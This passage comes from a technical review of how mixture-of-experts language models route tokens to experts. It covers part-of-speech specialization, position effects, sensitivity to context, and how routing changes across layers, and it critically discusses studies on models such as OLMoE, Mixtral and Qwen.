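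The percentages show where a word goes, not what share of an expert's tokens it makes up. Suppose that religious words make up 0.1% of web text and all go to expert 7. If the load is even, expert 7 is the first choice for about 1.6% of all tokens. Religious words would then be only about 6% of those tokens, and the label "religion expert" would not describe the other 94%.

### Parts of speech

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) traces reports of grammatical experts back to a 2017 model for translating English into French, which had a layer with 2,048 experts. The best-known examples come from *ST-MoE* (Zoph and colleagues, 2022). Its model had an encoder that read the input and a decoder that wrote the output, each with six mixture-of-experts layers of 32 experts. In training, the encoder received text with some words or phrases replaced by numbered markers, and the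 decoder had to supply the missing words after the matching markers.

Zoph and colleagues ran a batch of text through the model and inspected the routing by hand. In the encoder, they found experts for punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, numbers, and visual descriptions such as "dark", "blue" and "upper". Every encoder layer also had at least one expert that specialized in the gap markers. They say they selected these examples and that many other experts had no clear theme, so such experts exist but may not be typical.

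They found no meaningful categories in the decoder. To put a number on the difference, they measured how widely the router spread the gap markers, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of markers that goes to expert $i$. The quantity $e^H$ can be read as the number of experts that would give the same entropy if they shared the markers equally. In the encoder, the entropy was 2.2 in the first of the six layers and 1.2 in the last, which corresponds to about nine and three experts. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, or about 30 of the 32 experts.

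Zoph and colleagues suspect that the training task caused this. The decoder's output consists largely of markers and short fragments, and its router balanced the load over groups of 456 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the encoder. In their example of the task, two of the five output tokens are markers. If that 40% share held for all tokens and the load were even, the markers would have to be spread over at least 13 experts. The later models OpenMoE and OLMoE support this explanation. They have only a decoder, but they were trained mainly on ordinary text or code, and they do have experts with recognizable word groups.

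A multilingual version of the same model provides better evidence that experts can respond to grammar. One encoder expert received English "for" and French "pour", and another received "of", "le", "la" and the Chinese and Japanese particles 的 and の. These words have different token IDs but similar grammatical functions. Zoph and colleagues found no experts for particular languages, whereas OpenMoE did. They attribute this to load balancing, because each group of tokens contained only two to four texts. If those texts were all in French, every expert would have had to process some French.

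It is not clear how much this specialization helps a model. Zoph and colleagues point out that models with fixed random routing, in which a hash function assigns tokens to experts, perform about as well as some models with learned routers.

### Can routing predict grammar?

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested six models systematically instead of relying on hand-picked examples. They used 5,000 English sentences in which every word is labeled as a noun, verb, adjective or other part of speech. When a word was split into several tokens, each token took the word's label, so both parts of "humanities" counted as nouns. They recorded each token's expert path, meaning the experts that the router selected in each successive layer.

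They measured specialization within layers in two ways. One was the share of a part of speech that goes to the $k$ experts that handle it most, where $k$ is the number of experts the model uses per token. This can be high simply because some experts are popular with all words. The other measure avoids that problem by comparing the mix of parts of speech in an expert, $q$, with the mix in the whole collection, $p$:

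$$D = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The sum over the parts of speech $c$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for an expert whose mix matches that of the collection. Finally, they trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path alone.

| Model | Experts used per token | Share to the top $k$ experts | Chance level | Average divergence | Accuracy from paths |
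|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.21 | 86% |
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.23 | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.60 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.73 | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.53 | 75% |

In all six models, parts of speech are far more concentrated in particular experts than they would be under even routing. The concentration is about twice the chance level in Mixtral and DBRX and almost six times in Qwen1.5-MoE, and the divergence shows much the same pattern. The pattern is clearest for punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, the two leading experts for punctuation handled 85% of it, while the top two experts' share of nouns, verbs or adjectives never exceeded 62% in any layer.

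The high prediction accuracies don't show that routers recognize grammar, because guessing the most common part of speech for each word is 91% accurate, which is better than any model's result. If a router responded only to token IDs, its paths would still contain enough information to recover much of that accuracy. Antoine and colleagues reply that their network is never given the word itself, which is true, but the path may reveal which word it was. Words with two roles would be a better test. If "run" took different paths as a noun and as a verb, the token ID could not explain the difference.

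OLMoE's low accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. The network received each path as a list of expert numbers, 64 entries long for Mixtral. These numbers are arbitrary labels (expert 40 is no more similar to expert 41 than to expert 3), so a list drawn from 64 labels is probably harder to decode than one drawn from eight. The three models with 60 or more experts per layer have the three lowest accuracies. OLMoE also has only 16 layers, the fewest of the six. It is more specialized than Mixtral and DBRX on the divergence measure, which doesn't depend on this network.

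Two studies also report grammatical patterns. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that expert paths group tokens by linguistic function, both with ordinary routers and with a new design where neighboring layers share one. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) finds that a bilingual model tends to route grammar test items to experts 1 and 3 and syntax test items to experts 3 to 5. Expert 3 is used for both, and no category relies on a single expert.

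### Position in the text

A router might also treat the 10th token of a text differently from the 1,000th. The router receives no position number, but attention uses the distances between tokens, so the hidden state can contain some information about position.

Xue and colleagues found that some OpenMoE experts were more active at certain positions and that tokens at consecutive positions tended to go to similar experts. Position had a smaller effect than token ID, as measured by the standard deviation across experts. The effect may come from the words rather than their position, because texts often begin with titles, headings or import statements, so the words near the start differ from those further on.

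Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, make the stronger claim that position plays a crucial role in routing. They trained a linear classifier, about as simple as the router itself, to predict each token's position in a 256-token sequence from its hidden state just before OLMoE's first router.

| What the classifier predicted | Accuracy | Chance |
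|---|---|---|
| First or second half | 91.7% | 50% |
| Which quarter | 75.9% | 25% |
| Which block of 16 tokens | 41.8% | 6.3% |
| Exact position | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Odd or even position | 49.9% | 50% |

The hidden state thus roughly indicates position, and a linear router could use this information. More direct evidence from the same study suggests that OLMoE's router does not, because each expert's activity only fluctuated around its average from one position to the next. In Switch, an older model that uses one expert per token, some experts were much more active than others over long stretches. Bershatsky and Oseledets say that this could come from using a single expert or even from a software bug. A more direct test would be to put the same passage at different positions and compare its routing.

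### Neighboring tokens

Adjacent tokens often share experts. This is different from responding to absolute position, because an expert could be active for ten tokens in a row anywhere in a text. Bershatsky and Oseledets found that such runs are longer in OLMoE than random selection would produce, especially in the middle layers.

In Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues counted how often a token and the next one had the same first-choice expert. On eight kinds of text, this happened 14–15% of the time in layer 0, barely above the 12.5% expected by chance. In layer 15, the figure was 24–28%, and in the last layer, 20–26%. They also counted how often the two tokens had at least one expert in common. Two random pairs out of eight experts overlap with a probability of

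$$1 - \frac{6}{8} \times \frac{5}{7} \approx 46\%$$

and the observed rate in layer 15 was 62–67%.

Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026), in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, studied eight models, most of them much newer than Mixtral. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less work if the tokens share experts. They measured the average fraction of a token's $k$ experts that the next token also uses, so their figures are not directly comparable with the first-choice rates for Mixtral.

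Their baseline allows for the fact that some experts are popular everywhere. If the router picks expert $e$ with probability $p_e$, two unrelated tokens share on average a fraction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_e p_e^2$$

of their experts. This equals $k/N$ if all $N$ experts are equally popular and is higher otherwise.

| Model | Experts used per token | Baseline | Adjacent tokens | Tokens four apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
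| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 25.3% | 35.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 of 64 | 14.0% | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 of 128 | 11.9% | 43.1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 9.8% | 44.7% | 33.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 of 384 | 4.0% | 29.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 of 512 | 3.6% | 42.0% | 28.1% |

The overlap is much further above the baseline in the newer models. It is almost 12 times the baseline in Qwen3-Next-80B, compared with 1.4 times in Mixtral. This is partly because the baseline falls as the number of experts grows, but the overlap itself is also higher in most of the newer models. The number of experts can't be the only cause, because Kimi-K2.5 has three times as many experts as Qwen3-235B but less overlap.

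Adjacency explains only part of the overlap. In Qwen3-30B, the overlap falls from 43% for adjacent tokens to 36% for tokens two apart, then declines slowly. Tokens from one answer usually share a topic, language and format, while the baseline mixes all answers, so much of the remaining overlap may come from what the whole passage has in common. In Qwen2-57B, by contrast, the overlap has practically disappeared at a distance of four.

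How many experts adjacent tokens share barely depends on whether the drafted token is correct. In Qwen3-235B, tokens that the large model rejected shared 49% of their experts with the preceding token, compared with 45% for accepted tokens. Sharing varies more between layers. In layer 0 of Qwen3-30B, where hidden states reflect little more than the token ID, adjacent tokens share 9.4% of their experts, almost exactly the baseline for that layer. In the middle layers, they share around 40%. Neighboring tokens are usually different words, so if the routers in those layers also responded only to token ID, the overlap should have stayed close to the baseline.

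## Does the same token go to the same expert in every context?

In 2024, Xue and colleagues concluded that OpenMoE routes a token by its ID, almost regardless of context. They suggested that developers could remove the trainable router after the first phase of training, since a fixed assignment of tokens to experts would route them in nearly the same way.

Xue and colleagues based their conclusion on counts of where each token went across all its occurrences, which cannot show whether the same token goes to the same expert in every context. Suppose a router picks one of 32 experts for each token, and sends "bank" to expert 1 in texts about rivers and to expert 2 in texts about money. Over a mixed collection, "bank" goes to only two experts, so its routing looks highly concentrated even though context decides every choice. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*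 raises the same objection, that Xue and colleagues did not check whether a given token goes to the same experts when its context changes.

### One word, two meanings

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas, 2024) tested whether context affects routing in Switch models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. The study used pairs of words whose similarity people had rated, with a passage of context for each word, and checked whether similar words were routed similarly. In the encoder, the average correlation between the ratings and the routing was 0.28 for the words alone and 0.38 for the words in context. In the decoder, it rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, although it rose by about 0.1 in the versions with 64 and 128 experts. Most of the pairs consist of two different words, so this is indirect evidence about a single token. Switch's encoder can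 also use the text after a word, which the decoder-only models in most of this literature cannot.

In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested six decoder-only models on 1,000 sentence pairs from the Words in Context (WiC) dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in "Sound carries well over water". If routing depended only on token ID, whether the senses matched would make no difference to how many experts the two occurrences share.

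The prompt asks the model to define the word in context and includes the start of a reply, ending with the target word. If Olson and colleagues read the routing at that final word, as the design implies, the words just before it are identical in every prompt, so any difference in routing must come from the sentence earlier in the prompt. This control is strict, but it is artificial because a request for a definition may lead the model to infer a sense of the word that it would not infer when processing ordinary text.

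They counted the shared experts $o$ in each layer and corrected for chance:

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

Two random selections of $k$ experts out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ experts on average. This chance overlap scores 0, and identical selections score 1. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so its chance overlap is 0.25. Two occurrences of a token that share six experts score $(6 - 0.25)/(8 - 0.25)$, or 0.74.

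In all six models, words with the same sense shared more experts than words with different senses (p < 0.001), but the effect is small. Olson and colleagues give its size only in a plot, where the average differences reach about 0.06 at most. The table shows how many experts a difference of that size amounts to.

| Model | Routed experts per token | Experts per layer that a difference of 0.06 represents |
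|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 2 of 8 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 of 16 | 0.06 |

Even in DeepSeek-R1, changing a word's sense replaces less than half an expert out of eight on average. The overlap stays far above chance when the senses differ, with scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 in most layers of the two DeepSeek models. The effect of sense is stronger in the middle layers than on average. It also tends to grow with model size, though Llama 4 Scout is an exception and the models differ in many other ways.

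The routers may be responding to topic rather than word sense, since two sentences that use "carry" in the same sense are also more likely to share a topic. In either case, the routers would be using context.

Olson and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the sentence and replacing the word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", a near-synonym here, or with "notable", which has a different meaning. In all six models, the equivalent word shared more experts with the original than the non-equivalent word did (p < 0.0001). This is weaker evidence about context, because a linear router can group similar words without using the rest of the sentence, as OpenMoE's may do.

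The exact token still matters a great deal in these models. In a side study of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the five experts that received "Wait" most often and the five that received "wait" most often had only one expert in common.

### How much of the selection changes

A word's sense is only one part of its context. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* measures the effect of a gradual change in the preceding text. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, selects 8 of 256 experts. It wrote a sorting function in the programming language C hundreds of times from one prompt, and many of the answers began identically before splitting into different versions. For 20 pairs of such answers, the study compares the experts at equal distances after the split, using the Jaccard similarity. Converted into shared experts, the results are roughly:

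| | Just after the split | 200 tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Same token in both answers | 5.9 of 8 | 3.6 of 8 |
| Different tokens | 3.3 of 8 | 1.3 of 8 |

Random selection would give 0.25. A token keeps fewer than half of its experts once the preceding texts have diverged, even though both are C programs for the same task. That is still slightly more than two different tokens share in almost identical text. Token and context both have large effects on the selection here, but the figures come from one task and one model, so the balance may differ elsewhere.

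In *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts were active while a model was producing a particular token. A Qwen model ended its answers to ten math problems with the same end marker, but the routing used to produce that marker differed by problem. Among the answers whose routing was most similar to a given answer's, fewer than 5% belonged to a different problem. In gpt-oss, the routing used to produce the fixed markers that introduce the final answer separated low, medium and high reasoning effort with less than 1% error.

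These error rates show that routing contains information about context, but context may change only a small part of the selection, because a small difference is enough to tell two groups apart if it is consistent across layers. The setup also fixes the token the model is about to write, but the token it has just read may vary, so some of the difference could come from that token's ID.

Two further studies compare the same token across contexts and also find differences. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* reports that a colon takes different expert paths depending on its function, and Zhou and colleagues find that the same few tokens rely on different neurons in different domains.

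### Why similar hidden states share experts

The router receives only the hidden state, so context can affect routing only by changing that vector. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) bases its account of specialization on this. It starts from the fact that a linear router, $s = W_r x$, gives similar hidden states similar scores, which may also explain OpenMoE's word groups. Very different hidden states may still get the same scores, because the router may not respond to the direction in which they differ.

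Their Proposition 1 states this as a bound:

$$\lVert W_r x - W_r x' \rVert \le \lVert W_r \Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (x - x') \rVert + \lVert W_r (I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states, which account for most of their total size. The norm $\lVert W_r \Pi \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch such a vector. The difference between two tokens' scores is at most $\lVert W_r \Pi \rVert$ times the difference between their hidden states along the main directions, plus a remainder for the other directions. The proof splits $x - x'$ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

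A small example shows what the bound allows. Consider a layer that selects one of two experts, with hidden states of only two coordinates and the router

$$W_r = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Expert 1's score is the first coordinate and expert 2's is its negative. The second coordinate has no effect.

| Token | Hidden state | Distance from A | Scores | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
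| A | (2, 1) | 0 | 2, −2 | 1 |
| B | (1.9, 1) | 0.1 | 1.9, −1.9 | 1 |
| C | (2, −5) | 6 | 2, −2 | 1 |
| D | (−2, 1) | 4 | −2, 2 | 2 |

If $\Pi$ keeps both coordinates, the remainder is zero and the router's greatest sensitivity is $\sqrt{2}$. The scores of A and B can then differ by at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1$, or about 0.14, and they differ by exactly this maximum. For A and C, the bound is 8.5, but the scores are identical. C is further from A than D is, yet only D goes to a different expert from A.

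Similar scores can still lead to different selections when two experts are almost tied. The hidden states (0.05, 1) and (−0.05, 1) are as close together as A and B, but they go to different experts. Real models have many near ties among the lower-ranked experts. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 in the tenth layer of several models, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only have swapped the ranks of two selected experts.

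They therefore overstate their case when they call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. Tokens A and C show that it isn't necessary, and near ties show that it isn't always sufficient.

Their measurements fit the more modest version. In the middle layer of five models, they compared all pairs of tokens within 16 web texts. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores in every model, while tokens with dissimilar hidden states had scores that were sometimes similar and sometimes not. They also averaged the hidden states in each of 100 web texts and 100 math texts, then compared whole texts. Texts with similar averages used similar experts, and pairs of one web text and one math text had less similar averages than pairs from the same source. This difference in hidden states would explain why experts can favor a domain.

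### The "apple" test and OpenMoE's training

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding, and recorded which experts it activated in gpt-oss-20b. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. When they did the same with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context, routing in the deeper layers again depended on context. These are single examples, and they did not compare two everyday contexts, which would also change the hidden state somewhat. The larger tests are better evidence and show the same pattern.

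Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick believe that OpenMoE gave a different result because of insufficient training, but they do not test this. One of OpenMoE's benchmark scores offers some support. Xue and colleagues tested OpenMoE-8B on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and it scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. If its hidden states did not separate the senses of a word, its router could not have chosen experts by sense. However, TinyLLaMA, a smaller non-MoE model, scored 50.1% after almost three times as much training (3 trillion tokens against 1.1 trillion). The low score may therefore reflect the size of these models more than the length of their training.

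Other evidence counts against the explanation. The experts' shares of "ed" and "an" hardly changed between OpenMoE's checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training), even after Xue and colleagues changed the training data and the training task. But these shares are averages over all contexts, so routing could have become more sensitive to context without changing them.

The measure is a more likely explanation than the training. Xue and colleagues' counts could not have revealed an effect of the size Olson and colleagues found, and OpenMoE may well have had one. Xue and colleagues released five checkpoints, so anyone could check this by running Olson and colleagues' test on them.

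### Same question, different experts

If routing depends on context, one might expect texts about the same problem to use the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions written by 60 reasoning models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing assignments, then used Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between pairs of these sets.

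Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, and by about the same amount between one model's solutions to different problems. It overlapped much more between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. Which model wrote a solution therefore affects routing about as much as which problem it solves. This makes sense if the hidden states reflect the wording, layout and reasoning habits in a solution as well as the mathematics.

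The result is weaker evidence against subject specialists than it may seem. All 30 problems are competition mathematics, so an expert for mathematics would be active in every solution. The comparison also lacks a baseline of different models solving different problems. If their overlap were far below 60%, then which problem is being solved would clearly matter. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets. If each set contained three-quarters of a layer's experts, two random sets would also have an overlap of 60%.

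In another experiment, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick followed routing from the prompt into the answer. They gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, pairs of requests that differed in one respect. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, some asked about one concept in plain or mathematical language, and some asked for solutions to math problems in different languages. Expert use was almost identical for the two prompts in a pair. Once the model began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

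This makes sense if routing follows hidden states. Two requests that differ only in the language they ask the model to answer in can share nearly all their tokens, while the answers use different ones. Studies of specialization that record routing only on exam questions, as the work on standing committees mainly did, may miss differences that appear when the model answers.

In an extreme case, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts in its later layers while reading a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The two sets of experts diverged as it wrote its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, using a single paragraph of text to choose them. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10% on four topics, but the loss on answers rose substantially.

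They suspect the model's fixed answer format is responsible. Every gpt-oss reply opens with the same markers and a similar phrase, so the last layers may already be preparing that opening while the model reads. Consistent with this, the effect weakened when they removed the chat formatting. They also did not find a comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first.

### Does specialization belong to the hidden states or the router?

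Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that specialization is "an emergent property of the representation space, not of the routing architecture itself". Part of this is true by definition. The router computes its choice from the hidden state, so hidden states would explain the routing however specialized the experts were. For example, if a model had a perfect biology expert, that expert would receive biology tokens because their hidden states had something in common. Explaining routing by hidden states is therefore compatible with specialization, including specialization by subject.

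The other part, that the router contributes nothing of its own, is wrong. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the router's rows were (0, 1) and (0, −1) instead. The hidden states would be the same as before, but A and D would now share expert 1, and C would go to expert 2. The router therefore determines which differences between hidden states affect the selection. In Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's own analysis of load balancing, the router learns to ignore a direction that all hidden states share, so their analysis also gives the router a role of its own.

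Training ties the router to the experts as well. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive this from the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. Let $w_i$ be the router's row for a selected expert $i$, and let $u$ be any row of that expert's $W_{\text{gate}}$ or $W_{\text{up}}$. For a token with hidden state $x$,

$$\nabla_{w_i} \mathcal{L} = \gamma\, x, \qquad \nabla_{u} \mathcal{L} = \delta\, x$$

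where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. Both updates point along $x$ and differ only in size and sign. The prediction loss gives no update to the router's row for an unselected expert. The row that selects an expert and the weights with which the expert reads its input therefore develop from the same tokens.

Ahrac and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B respond more strongly to tokens that their router rows score highly, using the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE, they then removed the direction of each selected expert's router row from that expert's input, one layer at a time, while keeping the selection and the routing weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction taken from the expert's own weights. The experts evidently use the information by which the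 router selects their tokens, which would not happen if the router merely distributed tokens among interchangeable experts.

Another of their experiments partly supports Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick. In a billion-parameter model, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states that each expert had received. They sent each token to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to the token's own hidden state. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40. At this scale, grouping similar hidden states seems to work almost as well as a learned router.

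But the hidden states also depend on the experts. Each expert adds its output to the residual stream, so earlier experts partly shape the groups that a later router finds. It therefore makes little sense to attribute specialization in a trained model to the hidden states or the router alone. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick have a stronger case for their narrower claim that hidden states need not be organized as people would organize them. Training favors groupings of tokens that help prediction, whether or not people have names for them, so even a sharply specialized expert may have no simple description.

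## How does specialization change from layer to layer?

Expert numbers have no meaning beyond their own layer. Swapping experts 5 and 9 in a single layer, along with the matching rows of the router, would not change the model's behavior. Specialization can therefore be stable across layers in only two senses. Neighboring layers may group tokens in similar ways, or a token's expert in one layer may help predict its expert in the next.

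Researchers have to match up the experts in different layers before they can compare how those layers group tokens. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu and colleagues studied a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. They counted how often tokens moved from each expert in one layer to each expert in the next, then renumbered the experts so that as many tokens as possible kept the same number. After this, an average of 62% of tokens had first-choice experts with the same number in two consecutive layers. If the choices were unrelated, the figure would be little more than 6%, so neighboring layers in this model sort tokens in similar ways.

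Expert selections can be more closely related between some layers than others. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) found that the selections in layers 1 to 7 of gpt-oss-20b are closely related to one another, while those around layer 11 are less related to either the early or the late layers. Similar unevenness appears when systems try to load experts into fast memory ahead of time. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) describes a system that predicts experts one layer ahead. It correctly predicts 64.7% of the experts used overall, but the share in individual layers ranges from 1% to 84%. *LayerScope* (2025) reports that the patterns useful for such predictions differ between groups of layers in Mixtral, DeepSeek, Moonlight and Qwen3 models.

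### From the current token to the next one

In OLMoE, the average vocabulary specialization of a layer's experts is higher in later layers, counting only the first-choice expert for each token. Its later layers also specialize more by the token the model is about to predict than by the token it is reading. This makes sense because the hidden state starts out as a representation of the current token and has to determine the next one by the last layer.

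Both kinds of preference appear in layer 7, about halfway through the model. Expert 37, the dates and sports expert, is also usually the first choice when the model is about to predict "anniversary" (90%), "week" (84%) or "season" (76%). Adjacent words are often related, so one preference may partly reflect the other. The experts' outputs show a similar trend with depth. Herbst and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE's late layers promote much narrower sets of words.

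In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi and colleagues compared hundreds of C programs that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had written for the same task. Their results show how the influence of the current token changes from layer to layer. The table shows approximately how many experts, out of eight, two tokens from different programs share, calculated from the paper's similarity scores.

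| Layer (of 0–39) | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 26 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 38 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

In the first layer, the token largely determines which experts the model selects. By layer 14, two occurrences of the same token share fewer experts, while two different tokens share almost twice as many as in the first layer. Hayashi and colleagues think this is because context makes the same token's hidden states less alike and different tokens' hidden states more alike. They found no difference in routing between layers that use the model's two types of attention, so the change seems to depend on depth.

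Part of the increase for different tokens may occur simply because the router selects some experts very often. In layer 14, it selected one expert for 67% of all tokens, so two unrelated tokens would both use that expert about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), whatever their contexts. The random-selection baseline of 0.25 shared experts doesn't account for such popular experts.

### Language at the ends, subject in the middle

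Translations vary the language while keeping the meaning the same. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged the routing weights over each sentence and measured how far they differed from those for the English version. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b, the difference is large in the early and late layers and small in the middle. The exception is Phi-3.5-MoE's first two layers, which use the same few experts for every language. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, shows this U-shape clearly only for languages it can partly process, such as French and Chinese.

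Languages share experts in the middle layers only to the extent that the model understands those languages. Routing for Bambara, a West African language that the models barely understand, stays far from English routing in every layer. In the middle layers of OLMoE, the correlation between a language's routing distance from English and the model's reading comprehension in that language is between −0.80 and −0.95. The correlation is weaker in gpt-oss-20b, at −0.40 to −0.60.

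An intervention suggests that sharing these experts across languages helps the model. Bandarkar and colleagues identified middle-layer experts that three models used heavily for math or medicine questions in English, then raised the router's scores for those experts when the questions were in other languages. Performance improved by 1–2%, while similar changes in other layers made it worse.

Routing for medical and math texts differs most from routing for general text in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, though the effect is weaker. Format may account for some of the difference, because the medical and math texts were instructions and exercises, while the general texts were ordinary sentences. Still, a study that examined only the first or last layer could easily overestimate the role of language and underestimate the role of subject.

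### Unrelated prompts, the same experts

Specialization increases with depth in OLMoE, but the later layers of gpt-oss-20b use nearly the same experts to process an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who reported the gpt-oss-20b result, attribute such convergence to a direction shared by all hidden states in a text. In gpt-oss-20b this direction grows stronger with depth, so the hidden states become more alike.

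Researchers tested how similar a shared direction can make expert use across texts. Most of the models they examined used clearly different experts for texts from different domains. Repeating each text up to 12 times in the input, which strengthens the shared direction, made expert use about as similar for unrelated texts as for texts from one domain. Without repetition, near-total convergence appeared only in gpt-oss with its chat formatting. In Trinity-Mini, hidden states did not become more alike with depth.

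The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Vocabulary specialization measures where each token goes within a layer, while Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compare how often whole texts use each expert. For example, a layer could have two experts, one for words such as "the" and "of" and one for all other words. If the common words make up half of a legal text and half of a recipe, both texts use each expert 50% of the time, even though each token ID always goes to the same expert.

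Both results could have the same cause. If late layers route by what the model is about to write, their experts will specialize in predicted tokens. Prompts that lead to the same opening words, as they do in gpt-oss, will then use similar experts no matter how different their subjects are.

### What the router can read

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, by Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, offers a more general account of how layers differ. It starts from the linear router, which ignores some directions in the hidden state. An expert's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that expert's row of the router matrix $W_r$. With $N$ experts, the rows span at most $N$ directions, and anything perpendicular to all of them has no effect on the scores. One can therefore split every hidden state $h$ exactly into two parts:

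$$h = \underbrace{VV^\top h}_{\text{readable}} + \underbrace{(I - VV^\top)\,h}_{\text{unreadable}}, \qquad W_r\,(I - VV^\top)\,h = 0$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the router's rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, computes them from $W_r$. In the earlier two-expert example, only the first coordinate affected the scores, so the hidden state (2, −5) has the readable part (2, 0) and the unreadable part (0, −5). The selected expert receives both parts, but only the readable part affects which expert the router selects.

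The readable part has at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of the 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's first-choice expert from each part.

| Part of the hidden state | Accuracy for the current layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | about 99% | about 35% |
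| Unreadable | about 67% | about 65–75% |

The 99% is almost guaranteed, because the readable part determines the choice. Ye and colleagues interpret the other results to mean that the information that drives routing in one layer soon becomes irrelevant, and that the experts turn unreadable content into the next layer's readable signal. They say the readable part has almost no information about the next layer's choice, but 35% is substantial when random guesses among 32 experts would be right only about 3% of the time. The unreadable part also has far more dimensions for a probe to use, which could explain much of its advantage.

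Ye and colleagues also found that the readable part changes much more between adjacent layers than the unreadable part, and they describe the readable part as rotating. Some of this difference follows from the method. Each layer has its own router, so the split uses different directions in each layer. Even if a hidden state did not change between two layers, its readable parts could point in quite different directions, while the unreadable part, which makes up nearly all the dimensions, would stay almost the same. The result is good evidence that routers in different layers read different directions, but weaker evidence that the experts rewrite the signal.

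### Are token, language and position really absent?

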